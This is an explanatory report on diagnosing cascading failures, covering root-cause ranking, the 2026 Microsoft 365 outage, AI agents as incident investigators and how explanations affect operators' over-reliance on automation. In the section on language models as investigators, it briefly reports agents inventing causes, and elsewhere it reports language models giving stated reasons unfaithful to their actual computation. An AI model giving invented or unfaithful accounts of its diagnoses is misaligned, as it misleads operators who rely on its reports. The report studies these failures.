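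Suppose an earlier cooling failure in the invented plant set off 110 different alarms, and 108 of them are among tonight's 120. The two floods have 122 different alarms between them, so the match is 108/122, or 89%. The software correctly labels tonight's flood "cooling-water failure". But the label omits the steam valve, and an operator who sees a good match could stop looking. The software should also list the 12 alarms that weren't in the earlier flood, because they include the heater's seven.

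A classifier must also identify the fault early. If it needs all 120 alarms, the operator gets the answer at 2:08. Using only the first 20 would give an earlier answer, but those alarms could fit several faults. Accuracy on complete recordings is therefore a poor measure of a classifier's value in a control room. Plants also have few serious alarm floods to train a classifier on, so engineers often have to add simulated ones, which may lack the broken sensors and unfinished repairs present in real floods.

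A plant could test whether the software helps by running the same simulated alarm floods with and without it and timing how long operators take to choose the right action. Some floods should contain a second fault, and some should be of a kind the software has never processed.

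## Finding where a cascade began

Once operators can read the alarms, they have to work out which system to repair. The system with the worst symptoms is often affected by a fault elsewhere. For example, if a service has to call a slow service thirty times to answer one customer, it accumulates thirty delays, even though the slow service's own response time may have risen by only a few hundredths of a second.

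Zhao and colleagues warn that the root cause may have neither the highest anomaly score nor the earliest start. An anomaly score measures how far a reading is from its usual value, often in standard deviations.

### Five services, one of them slow

A hypothetical hotel-booking site runs five services. The website calls Search when a customer looks for a room, and Booking when the customer chooses one. For each search, Search requests the prices of 30 rooms from Rates, one after another. Booking requests a single price from Rates and sends the confirmation to Email without waiting for a reply. At 10:10, customers complain that the site is slow.

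| Service | Waits for | Usual response (standard deviation) | Response now | Anomaly score | Abnormal since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Search, Booking | 1,000 ms (150) | 2,200 ms | 8 | 10:04 |
| Search | Rates, 30 times | 800 ms (100) | 2,000 ms | 12 | 10:03 |
| Booking | Rates, once | 300 ms (40) | 340 ms | 1 | – |
| Rates | Nothing | 20 ms (10) | 60 ms | 4 | 10:02 |
| Email | Nothing | 500 ms (100) | 1,000 ms | 5 | 9:40 |

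Ranking by score puts Search first and Rates fourth. An operator who followed that ranking might restart Search or give it more servers, but every search would still have to wait for Rates.

Tracing the dependencies gives a better answer. Search depends only on Rates, which became abnormal a minute earlier and still is. Rates depends on no other service, so the trace ends there. The delay in Rates also accounts for all of Search's slowdown, because each price takes 40 milliseconds longer than usual and 30 such delays add up to 1,200 milliseconds.

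Email cannot have slowed Search, because no service waits for Email. It has a separate problem that someone can look at later. An operator who looked only at start times would begin with Email, because it has been slow the longest.

Start times can also mislead, like the first alarm in a flood, because a sensitive limit on Search could flag it before Rates. If services record readings once a minute, cause and effect may appear in the same minute. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested an AI agent on incidents from OpenRCA, a public collection of 335 failures in online services. When they deleted an instruction to favour the anomaly that began first, the agent solved eight more cases overall. They treat this as a description of their data, not a proven effect, but it is a reason to use start times only alongside other evidence.

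### Ranking on the dependency graph

Software can do the tracing. One common approach adapts PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

1. Draw an arrow from each service to the services it waits for.
2. Start an imaginary walker at the service where customers notice the trouble.
3. At each step, give the walker an 85% chance of following an arrow, with abnormal services more likely in proportion to their scores, and a 15% chance of returning to the start. Where no arrow leads onward, the walker stays put instead of following one.
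4. Rank the services by how much of its time the walker spends at each.

At the hotel site, the walker moves from the website to Search 12 times out of 13 and to Booking once, and both lead to Rates. It never reaches Email, and in the long run it spends 72% of its time at Rates, 15% at the website, 12% at Search and 1% at Booking.

This method works only if problems spread from a service to its callers, but retries can spread them from a caller to the service it calls. In the invented shop, the payment service overloaded the database with repeated lookups. The walker would follow the arrow from payments to the database and stay there, so the software would wrongly identify the database as the cause. An operator who can see retries counted separately might notice the mistake.

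If Rates recorded no measurements, the software might give it a score of zero, and the walker would stop at Search. Zhao and colleagues want such gaps marked explicitly, since a well-monitored service can otherwise look more suspicious just because it produces more evidence. The graph must also include whatever the services share. If Search and Email ran on the same overheating machine, no arrow would connect them, since neither waits for the other. The walker will also miss a wrong value, such as a bad exchange rate or one AI agent's mistaken conclusion, if every service that passes it on responds at normal speed.

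### Inferring causes from measurements

Causal inference tests whether a reading is abnormal given the readings that influence it. The hotel's software could learn from data on ordinary days that a search takes 200 milliseconds plus 30 times the response time of Rates. At 10:10 the formula predicts the 2,000 milliseconds that Search is taking, so Search itself is working normally. No other service explains the slowness of Rates or Email, so the software would report both as possible origins. The operator would have to recognize that only Rates could have slowed the searches.

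Without a dependency map, software can try to infer the links. One test, Granger causality, checks whether the past values of one reading improve the forecast of another. Other methods remove a link between two readings if a third explains it. For example, if the website and Rates slow down together, but the correlation disappears after accounting for Search, the software infers that Rates affects the website only through Search.

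These tests need far more data than an incident usually provides. OpenRCA's incidents last 30 minutes with readings about a minute apart, so each measurement has roughly 30 values. Gopal and Krishnan tried four such methods on one part of the collection and specified which type of measurement to examine. All four placed the faulty component in the top three less often than a simple ranking by largest anomaly, which did so in 64.3% of cases with the same hint. Without the hint, the simple ranking succeeded in only 14.3% of cases, close to chance. Knowing which measurements to examine therefore made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. Ranking by score picked the wrong service at the hotel site, but it can still beat a more sophisticated method that has too little data.

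Retries also cause trouble for the many causal methods that assume causes never form a loop. In the shop, slow payments caused more lookups, which made payments even slower. An unmeasured shared cause can also cause errors. When a network fault slows two services at once, the software may report that one slowed the other. Zhao and colleagues cite a comparison in which no causal method was best everywhere and good results on artificial systems often failed to carry over to real ones. They recommend treating a causal graph as a starting point whose assumptions engineers can inspect.

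### Comparing with recent changes

Engineers often begin by asking what has changed. Software can list every release, configuration change and traffic shift made shortly before the symptoms began, then remove those that could not have affected the service showing them. For each remaining change, engineers then compare equipment that has it with equipment that doesn't.

At the hotel site, someone had released a new version of Rates to half its servers at 10:01. Servers with the new version take 100 milliseconds and those with the old one take 20, which gives the average of 60. This is strong evidence that the new version caused the slowdown, because both halves received the same kind of traffic at the same time. The operator can strengthen it by undoing the release on two servers and checking whether they speed up.

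Retries can make the comparison between versions less clear. If Search resent its slow requests to other Rates servers, the servers running the old version would slow down too. A supplier's change may be missing from the list of changes because nobody at the company recorded it. Timing also can't show which of two simultaneous changes caused the problem. If the company had released the new version for the start of a sale, extra customers would have arrived at the same time.

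Engineers who search only the last day's changes for the cause of a cascade will miss a fault that has been dormant for months.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, a fault of that kind contributed to an outage that cut off most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, for almost 24 hours. The outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' surgeries and community health services in Britain, and some operations did not go ahead, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

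The outage began in a gateway, a large group of servers that accept users' connections and pass them to the services behind it. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, Microsoft's final report lists four contributing factors: a software defect, reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service), and peak demand in North America.

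The defect came from a fix that Microsoft began rolling out to the gateway in July. Under certain loads, the fix made tasks queue for the same internal resource until a server ran out of processor time and memory. It had run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that load tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines, while the queuing was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

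| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | A routing problem makes Teams time out, and automatic failover moves its traffic to a gateway that also serves Exchange Online |
| 16:20 | Users begin to lose service, at peak demand and with nearly 14% of gateway capacity out of use |
| Before 18:20 | More than 80% of the gateway's North American servers have stopped responding |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that the problem is missing servers and not a traffic spike |
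| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the gateway |
| 16:10 | Microsoft records the end of active disruption |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Losing 14% of the servers gives each of the others about 16% more work, even before Teams traffic arrives. Microsoft says this reduction alone would not have caused the outage, but the combined load triggered the defect. As servers stopped responding, traffic management sent their users to the remaining ones, which also failed. When North American capacity ran out, traffic management redirected users to other regions, which spread the failure worldwide. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained it, but they did not work because of a separate issue. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published an early explanation, did not describe that issue.

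According to El Cronista (2026), engineers ruled out a traffic spike at 19:20, three hours after users began to lose service. They had reason to suspect one, because when 80% of a group of servers stop responding, each remaining server receives five times its usual traffic, even if customers send no more requests than before. An engineer looking at one of those remaining servers would see an apparent surge. Showing the total number of requests beside the number of working servers might have settled the question sooner, although retries could also have raised the total. It is not clear from the published accounts which readings the engineers had.

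Tracing dependencies would have led operators to the gateway. A list of the previous day's changes would have included the Teams failover and probably the missing capacity, both of which contributed, but it would not have included the July fix. Comparing the first servers to fail with those that lasted longer might have drawn attention to their processor cores. Microsoft's explanation also changed. In its first public statement, the company traced the outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade. Lamanna then attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report attributed it to routine operations during an update.

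Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a release could not quickly reverse a change several months old, so once the engineers had found the defect, they built an update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it from its failed state, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use.

When servers came back, waiting traffic immediately overloaded them and they failed again. The engineers therefore updated large blocks together, in some cases more than half a region, and brought traffic back gradually. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to another gateway, but Exchange Online could not. Extending the time Exchange Online keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours helped protect the mail, and Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost. Windows Central's *Microsoft's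 Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

### A shared record of the investigation

Microsoft's engineers also struggled to keep a coherent picture of their hypotheses and decisions because diagnostic data was scattered across separate tracking systems. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that they worked in a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, according to an internal memo described in The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026).

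Reading all 11,000 messages from those 24 hours, at five seconds each, would take about 15 hours. If a team rejects an explanation in one chat, engineers in the other ten may keep investigating it. The responders were also relying on Teams, one of the affected products, although its chats worked for most of the outage.

Chat is useful for quick questions, but the state of the investigation belongs in one record that everyone can see. Zhao and colleagues set out what an AI investigator should record, and a human team needs much the same:

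- Facts, each with its source and the period it covers.
- Hypotheses, each with the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the check that would best separate it from its rivals.
- The result of each check, including whether the data was complete. "No errors in the logs" means little if half the logs never arrived.
- Decisions, with the person who approved each one, the expected result, and the way to undo it.

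At the hotel site, the list of hypotheses might look like this at 10:16:

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against or unexplained | Next check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are making too many searches | Search takes 2,000 ms | Searches per minute are normal; count complete to 10:11 | None | Rejected at 10:14 |
| The new version of Rates is slow | New version takes 100 ms, old takes 20 ms | Email is slow too | Undo the release on two servers | Open; Priya is checking |
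| Email has a separate fault | Slow since 9:40; nothing waits for it | Cause unknown | Ask the mail supplier | Wait until Search recovers |

If the check succeeds, the team might add a decision with a deadline, so that everyone knows when to accept that the explanation was wrong: "10:20, Tom approves undoing the release everywhere. Search should respond in under 1,000 ms by 10:25. If it doesn't, stop and reconsider."

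Rejected hypotheses should stay in the table, or an engineer who joins at 10:30 may propose the first one again. The record also needs to be stored on a system that the outage can't take down.

It is hard to say how much time a better record would have saved Microsoft. Silver's memo identifies the confusion as a problem but, as reported, does not measure the delay it caused. Microsoft reversed the change on part of the gateway twelve hours after ruling out a traffic spike, but the published accounts do not separate the time spent on diagnosis from the time spent building the update.

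### Language models as investigators

Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour, and plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose problems from system health data faster. So far, there is more evidence that such agents can identify faults in tests than there is that they shorten outages.

Only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues surveyed could change a running service. Twelve of the 22 had some evidence from live deployment or a user study. Under the survey's grading, such evidence shows that people use a system, but not that it improves outcomes. One of the two that could act, Nissist, had a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its own actions, but its developers tested it only on benchmarks. None of the 22 has evidence from a controlled comparison in live service. The survey found only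 one system with such evidence in the wider literature, Narya, which predicts failures of cloud machines and chooses from a small set of preventive actions.

Most of the other evidence comes from benchmarks. In OpenRCA, the agent receives half an hour of telemetry, about two gigabytes, and may have to name the faulty component, the reason for the fault, and when it began, to within a minute. The original study reported a best score of 11.3%. RCAFlow, a later system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows, scored higher, as did OpsHarness, which *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) tested with the model GPT-5.5. *SREGym* (2026), another benchmark, lets agents investigate and repair live test services.

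| Test | Score | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, original study | 11.3% | Every requested detail correct |
| OpenRCA, RCAFlow | 34.5% to 47.1% across three datasets | Every requested detail correct |
| OpenRCA, OpsHarness | 37.1% to 72.7% across the same datasets | Top-ranked answer correct |
| SREGym, diagnosis | 38.1% to 72.6% across agents and models | Correct diagnosis |
| SREGym, repair | 40.4% to 78.5% | Successful mitigation |

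The last OpenRCA result uses a different measure, so it is not directly comparable with the two above it. ITBench, which covers a wider range of IT work, also remains difficult. Frontier models score below 50% on a recent version, according to the title of the ITBench page cited in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a newer benchmark of 20 tasks. The citation's access date is September 2026, and newer models may have done better since.

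Agents do much better when given knowledge of the particular system they are investigating. Without its knowledge base, RCAFlow's scores fell to between 10.1% and 15.7%. Gopal and Krishnan used software to derive diagnostic rules from an agent's attempts in one deployment and the correct answers. When they gave the agent those rules in a similar deployment, the share of cases it solved completely rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. By contrast, the agent scored lower with a prescribed five-step reasoning procedure in all three comparisons, though none of those differences was statistically reliable. A company that installs a general-purpose investigator can therefore expect modest results until it supplies knowledge of its own systems and their typical faults.

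The agents also make mistakes that human investigators make. Gopal and Krishnan saw OpenRCA's reference agent skip some of the available files and settle on the first anomaly it detected. When SREGym's developers added unrelated disturbances, diagnosis got worse for every combination of agent and model. Several agents found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were pursuing. *EviRCA* (2026) describes letting agents explore raw telemetry freely as costly and unstable. In its system, conventional software extracts the anomalies and the language model does only the final reasoning.

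An agent can also name the right service without finding out why it failed. Many benchmarks give full credit for a lucky guess, but an operator then has no sound evidence for judging whether to trust it. OpenRCA 2.0 checks the chain of causes as well as the answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, 76.0% of answers named a correct service, but only 61.5% had a verified path from cause to symptom, and 20.7% identified the complete set of root causes. They also cite ORCA-bench, a test of on-call diagnosis in which agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases.

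### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark score tells a company how often an agent's answer is correct under test conditions. The effect on a human responder also depends on how much time a right answer saves and how much a wrong one wastes:

average time saved = (share right × minutes saved) − (share wrong × minutes lost)

Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and each right answer saves 20 minutes. If engineers need 15 minutes to reject a wrong answer, the agent saves an average of six minutes per incident. If wrong answers are so persuasive that engineers lose 40 minutes to each one, the same agent makes the average incident four minutes longer. The benchmark measures only how often the agent is right. An agent that reports when it cannot identify the cause may be more useful than one with a slightly higher score, because it wastes less of the engineers' time.

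Test conditions are also easier than a real outage in some ways. OpenRCA gives the agent the correct half-hour to search, and Gopal and Krishnan also told their agent whether to look for one cause or two. Microsoft's engineers, in contrast, had to find four contributing factors, one of them from July. In many benchmarks, researchers inject faults one at a time, but real faults can interact or occur in a supplier's system that the agent can't see. Better reasoning would not recover telemetry that nobody collected, and an agent investigating Microsoft's outage would first have needed access to all the scattered data that the engineers used.

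A company can partly test the agent by running it in shadow mode, where it investigates live incidents but responders don't see its conclusions. This shows whether the agent would have found the right cause before the responders did, but not whether they would have acted on its conclusions. To measure whether the agent helps, the company could give it to a randomly chosen half of its on-call teams, then compare how long each half takes to reach the first correct action and how many wrong actions they take before that. The comparison has to include incidents in which the agent found nothing, because otherwise it could look better by answering only the easy ones.

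## Using explanations to catch an automated system's errors

Engineers lose less time to a wrong diagnosis if they can quickly see that it is wrong. Developers of diagnostic software often add explanations to help them do this, assuming that people who notice a bad reason will reject the conclusion. In many experiments, however, explanations either did not change how often people accepted wrong answers or made people accept them more often.

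### What an operator needs from an explanation

An operator supervising an automated system needs to know what it is doing, why, what it expects to happen next and how sure it is. Suppose the hypothetical hotel-booking site had software that could undo releases by itself. At 10:20 it might display this:

"The system is undoing the 10:01 release of Rates. Servers with the new version take 100 ms and the others take 20 ms. Searches should take under 1,000 ms by 10:25. Confidence is 80%."

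The operator can check the comparison between servers immediately and the forecast five minutes later. The forecast can expose a wrong diagnosis even if the reason given for it seemed convincing.

Human-factors researchers call this kind of openness automation transparency. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls for it in nuclear plants, where operators must be able to understand and predict what automation does. A common model has three levels, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes as the system's goals, the reasons for its advice, and the projected outcome of following it. These levels resemble Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the software instead of the plant. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in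 Automation Reliability* includes uncertainty in the third level, but Tatasciore and colleagues treat confidence separately because a probability gives no insight into how the system works.

### Five kinds of explanation

| Kind | At the hotel-booking site | How an operator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | The 10:01 release and the response time of Rates appear in colour | Look at those readings, and at some that are not in colour |
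| Examples | "Similar to the slowdown of 3 March, which a Rates release caused" | Look for differences between the two incidents |
| Stated reasons | "The new version is slow, and every search waits for it 30 times" | Compare each claim with the measurements |
| Confidence figure | "80%" | Count how many past diagnoses marked 80% were right |
| Display of the plan | "Undo the release on two servers, wait a minute, then undo it on the rest" | Judge whether each step is safe, and watch whether it happens |

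Each kind of explanation leaves something out. Highlights show which inputs mattered but not how the software combined them. An example may resemble the current incident in every way except the cause. A clear plan may still rest on a wrong diagnosis.

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80 of every 100 diagnoses marked 80% are correct. Neural networks often don't meet this standard. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had to correct their model's figures before showing them to anyone.

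### Why a plausible explanation can be unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose the hotel's software has learned from past incidents that Rates is usually the cause, and names it almost every time. When an operator asks why, a language model writes a sentence about the 10:01 release. The sentence would pass a check against the measurements, because the release did happen and the new version is slow. But it isn't faithful, because on a night with no release the software would still name Rates and the language model would write about something else.

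A language model generates its stated reason the same way it generates its answer, and the reason may not describe the calculation behind the answer. Highlights that mark which parts of the input mattered can also be wrong. Many come from a separate program that changes parts of the input, records how the output varies, and fits a simple approximation of the system to the results. That approximation may be inaccurate for the case the operator is looking at.

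People can find an explanation persuasive even if it has no connection to the system. Bansal and colleagues studied an AI that answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They found no software that could write reasonable explanations for its answers, so one of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong option. When the AI chose a wrong option, people who read the argument for it did worse than people who saw only the AI's choice and its confidence.

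Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the stated reason from the input. If the hotel's software still names Rates with the same confidence after they delete the record of the release, then either the release did not matter or the other evidence was enough without it. Developers can run this test on recorded incidents, but an operator will rarely have time for it during an outage.

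### Automation bias and well-placed trust

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or to do nothing because the system has raised no alarm. FirstEnergy's operators made the second mistake in 2003. Experience does not reliably prevent this bias, as the experiment with radiologists showed.

Operators can make two kinds of error with an automated system's advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses the human-factors terms "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice. AI researchers usually call these over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measure over-reliance as the percentage of the system's wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance can be measured as the percentage of its right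 answers that they reject.

An operator who simply trusts a system more will accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, much as lowering an alarm's threshold catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. To reject fewer right answers and also accept fewer wrong ones, the operator has to get better at telling good advice from bad.

The difference is easy to miss in a summary of results. In this invented example, an operator reviews 100 of the software's diagnoses, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

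| Decision | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right diagnosis | 60 | 76 |
| Rejects a right diagnosis | 20 | 4 |
| Rejects a wrong diagnosis | 12 | 6 |
| Accepts a wrong diagnosis | 8 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions** | **72** | **82** |

Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 72 to 82, an improvement a vendor could truthfully advertise. But the operator now catches only six of the software's 20 errors, down from 12. Over-reliance (accepting the software's wrong answers) has risen from 40% to 70%, while under-reliance (rejecting its correct ones) has fallen from 25% to 5%.

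Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a correct diagnosis wastes five minutes and accepting a wrong one wastes 40, the operator loses 420 minutes without explanations and 580 with them.

It also depends on how often the software is right. If *p* is the share of right diagnoses and the operator's habits stay the same, explanations increase the number of correct decisions only when

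0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) > 0.75*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 60%. The agents' diagnosis scores on the SREGym benchmark fell on both sides of that line.

### Experiments on single decisions

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the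 effects nearly cancelled out.

Book reviews were a partial exception, since people who saw explanations caught more of the AI's mistakes. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors.

The researchers also tried showing people the argument for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. After rejecting the AI's answer, they still had to find the right one for themselves.

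*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds, or press a button. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

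| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions reduced the share of people who accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, but recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. People also found these designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse. During a cascade, even a 30-second wait reduces the time operators have to respond.

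Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people also accept wrong answers because checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading the highlights in a beer review takes nearly as much effort as reading the whole review. The researchers tested the idea on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path to the exit it chose. When it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

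On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because following a coloured line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help. Over-reliance also fell when people earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In one version, where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people tried it.

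This is encouraging because operators may need an hour to diagnose a cascade unaided, so a one-minute check would help them a lot. But the maze explanations always contained visible proof of the error. An operator reading a paragraph that blames overloaded Search servers can't see that it is wrong unless the display also shows that the servers' processors are nearly idle. Designers should therefore show each diagnosis next to the reading that could disprove it.

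### What the pooled results show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (both figures are adjusted for small samples). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

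Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered much more than explanations did. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they managed 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People scored 81% at identifying birds and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the software.

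These experiments mostly predate current AI models. The same researchers have since built a review that AI agents update automatically (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). By October 2026 it covered 420 papers on generative AI, and the results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most did not test the AI alone.

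In the newer collection, working with an AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because overall performance can improve even when people reject fewer of the AI's mistakes. The invented operator, for example, made more correct decisions with explanations but caught fewer errors. The researchers call their comparison of experiments with and without explanations exploratory, since the two groups may differ in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only limited human checking.

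These averages use whichever did better on a particular task, the human or the automated system, as the baseline. During an unfamiliar failure, people may not know in advance which that will be, so the averages don't show that a company can remove its operators.

### Transparency in control rooms and vehicle supervision

Research on safety-critical work is often more favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it as one of several reviews indicating that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

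Their own experiment had the same result. They asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with software advice that was right 75% of the time. A more transparent display showed which conditions the software had taken into account, such as obstacles on the route, and how each would affect the vehicles. Students with this display used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less effort.

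Marking each piece of advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. The students rejected more of the wrong advice when it was marked "somewhat" confident, but also more of the right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe similar behaviour in an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Updated confidence information made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes right.

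The vehicle experiments may have gone better than the review-reading ones because the students could easily check the software's calculation. The original figures stayed on a map beside it, so the students could compare two numbers instead of repeating the whole task. The researchers had also built the display from the calculation itself, so it accurately showed what the software had done.

Transparency does not always help people catch errors. In two earlier studies that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, it improved accuracy mainly because people accepted more correct advice. In another study, it made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a transparent display helped people reject wrong advice from a system they knew to be less reliable, but not from a highly reliable one. This is a problem in cascading failures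 because a system that has worked well for months may fail in unusual conditions.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped in nuclear control rooms when automation controlled individual components. They could not reproduce the benefit when automation carried out procedures, and they advise caution about extending the principle to automation that behaves like an agent.

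### When the explaining system has bad data

In most of these experiments, people make a series of unrelated decisions. In a cascade, a wrong decision changes the evidence for the next one. If the hotel's operator restarts Search by mistake, the next readings will include the effects of the restart, and the diagnostic software will use those readings too.

The software's own data may also be wrong. Suppose a network fault slows Rates and stops its measurements from arriving. The software then identifies Search as the origin, with 90% confidence, because everything Search depends on looks healthy. This explanation is easy to follow and accurately describes the calculation, and an operator who checks it against the same data will find nothing wrong. A second diagnostic program would probably give the same answer, since its data would have the same gap.

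Two experiments come close to this situation. In the meal experiment, the AI erred when it failed to recognise an ingredient in the photograph, so its explanation was sensible but about the wrong food. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) gave 142 students a vehicle task in which the software sometimes overlooked or miscalculated a condition on the route. Recommendations made the students' choices faster and more accurate overall, but made the students worse at judging whether the information on the display was correct. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine information more closely when they have to decide for themselves.

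In both experiments, people missed many errors even though they could see the correct answer in the photograph or on the map. The participants were online volunteers and students. Trained operators might notice more errors, but in a cascade they would have less to check the system's output against, and possibly nothing as direct as a photograph or map.

During a cascade, bad data can also make the software wrong far more often than usual. If the hypothetical operator kept the same habits while the software's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, correct decisions would drop to 63 in 100 without explanations and 43 in 100 with them. Explanations that normally helped the operator would then lead to more wrong decisions.

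Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through a fictional case in air traffic control, which they did not test on controllers. Software recommends an order for landing aircraft, but its data are at the edge of what its designers planned for, and small changes in the data keep changing the order. A controller who can't understand the recommendation in time may start to ignore the software altogether, or may accept the order anyway. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning controllers when the software approaches the limits of its design, though they admit that these limits can be hard to detect.

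Missing data are easier to detect. The hotel's software could put "Rates: no readings since 10:02" above its diagnosis, and a test search from outside the network would give the operator independent evidence. When important inputs are missing, the software could show the remaining data without a recommendation, which might prompt the operator to examine the data more closely. Operators would decide more slowly this way, so it suits failures that leave minutes or hours to respond. If there is time, they could also write down what they suspect before opening the software's diagnosis.

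A company can test these measures by replaying recorded incidents with some telemetry removed. It should keep separate counts of the wrong diagnoses operators accept and the correct ones they reject, because total accuracy can hide a rise in either. If the software is right 95% of the time, 100 ordinary incidents will contain only about five errors, so the test has to include many more cases where the software is wrong.

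## Staffing for quiet periods and sudden surges

An operator can reject a wrong diagnosis only if they are paying attention when it appears and have time to check it. Both are difficult with automated systems, which may run for weeks without intervention until several fail together and all require it within minutes. A company that hires for the average day will have operators who are bored most of the time, and it will have too few of them when many systems fail at once.

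### Watching for rare failures

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, fades quickly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers found similar declines among people watching for computer intrusions, running partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

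In this research, complacency means checking an automated system too rarely to notice that it has failed. This behaviour can be sensible, even though the word sounds like a criticism, because an operator with other work gains very little from checking software again after it has passed 99 checks.

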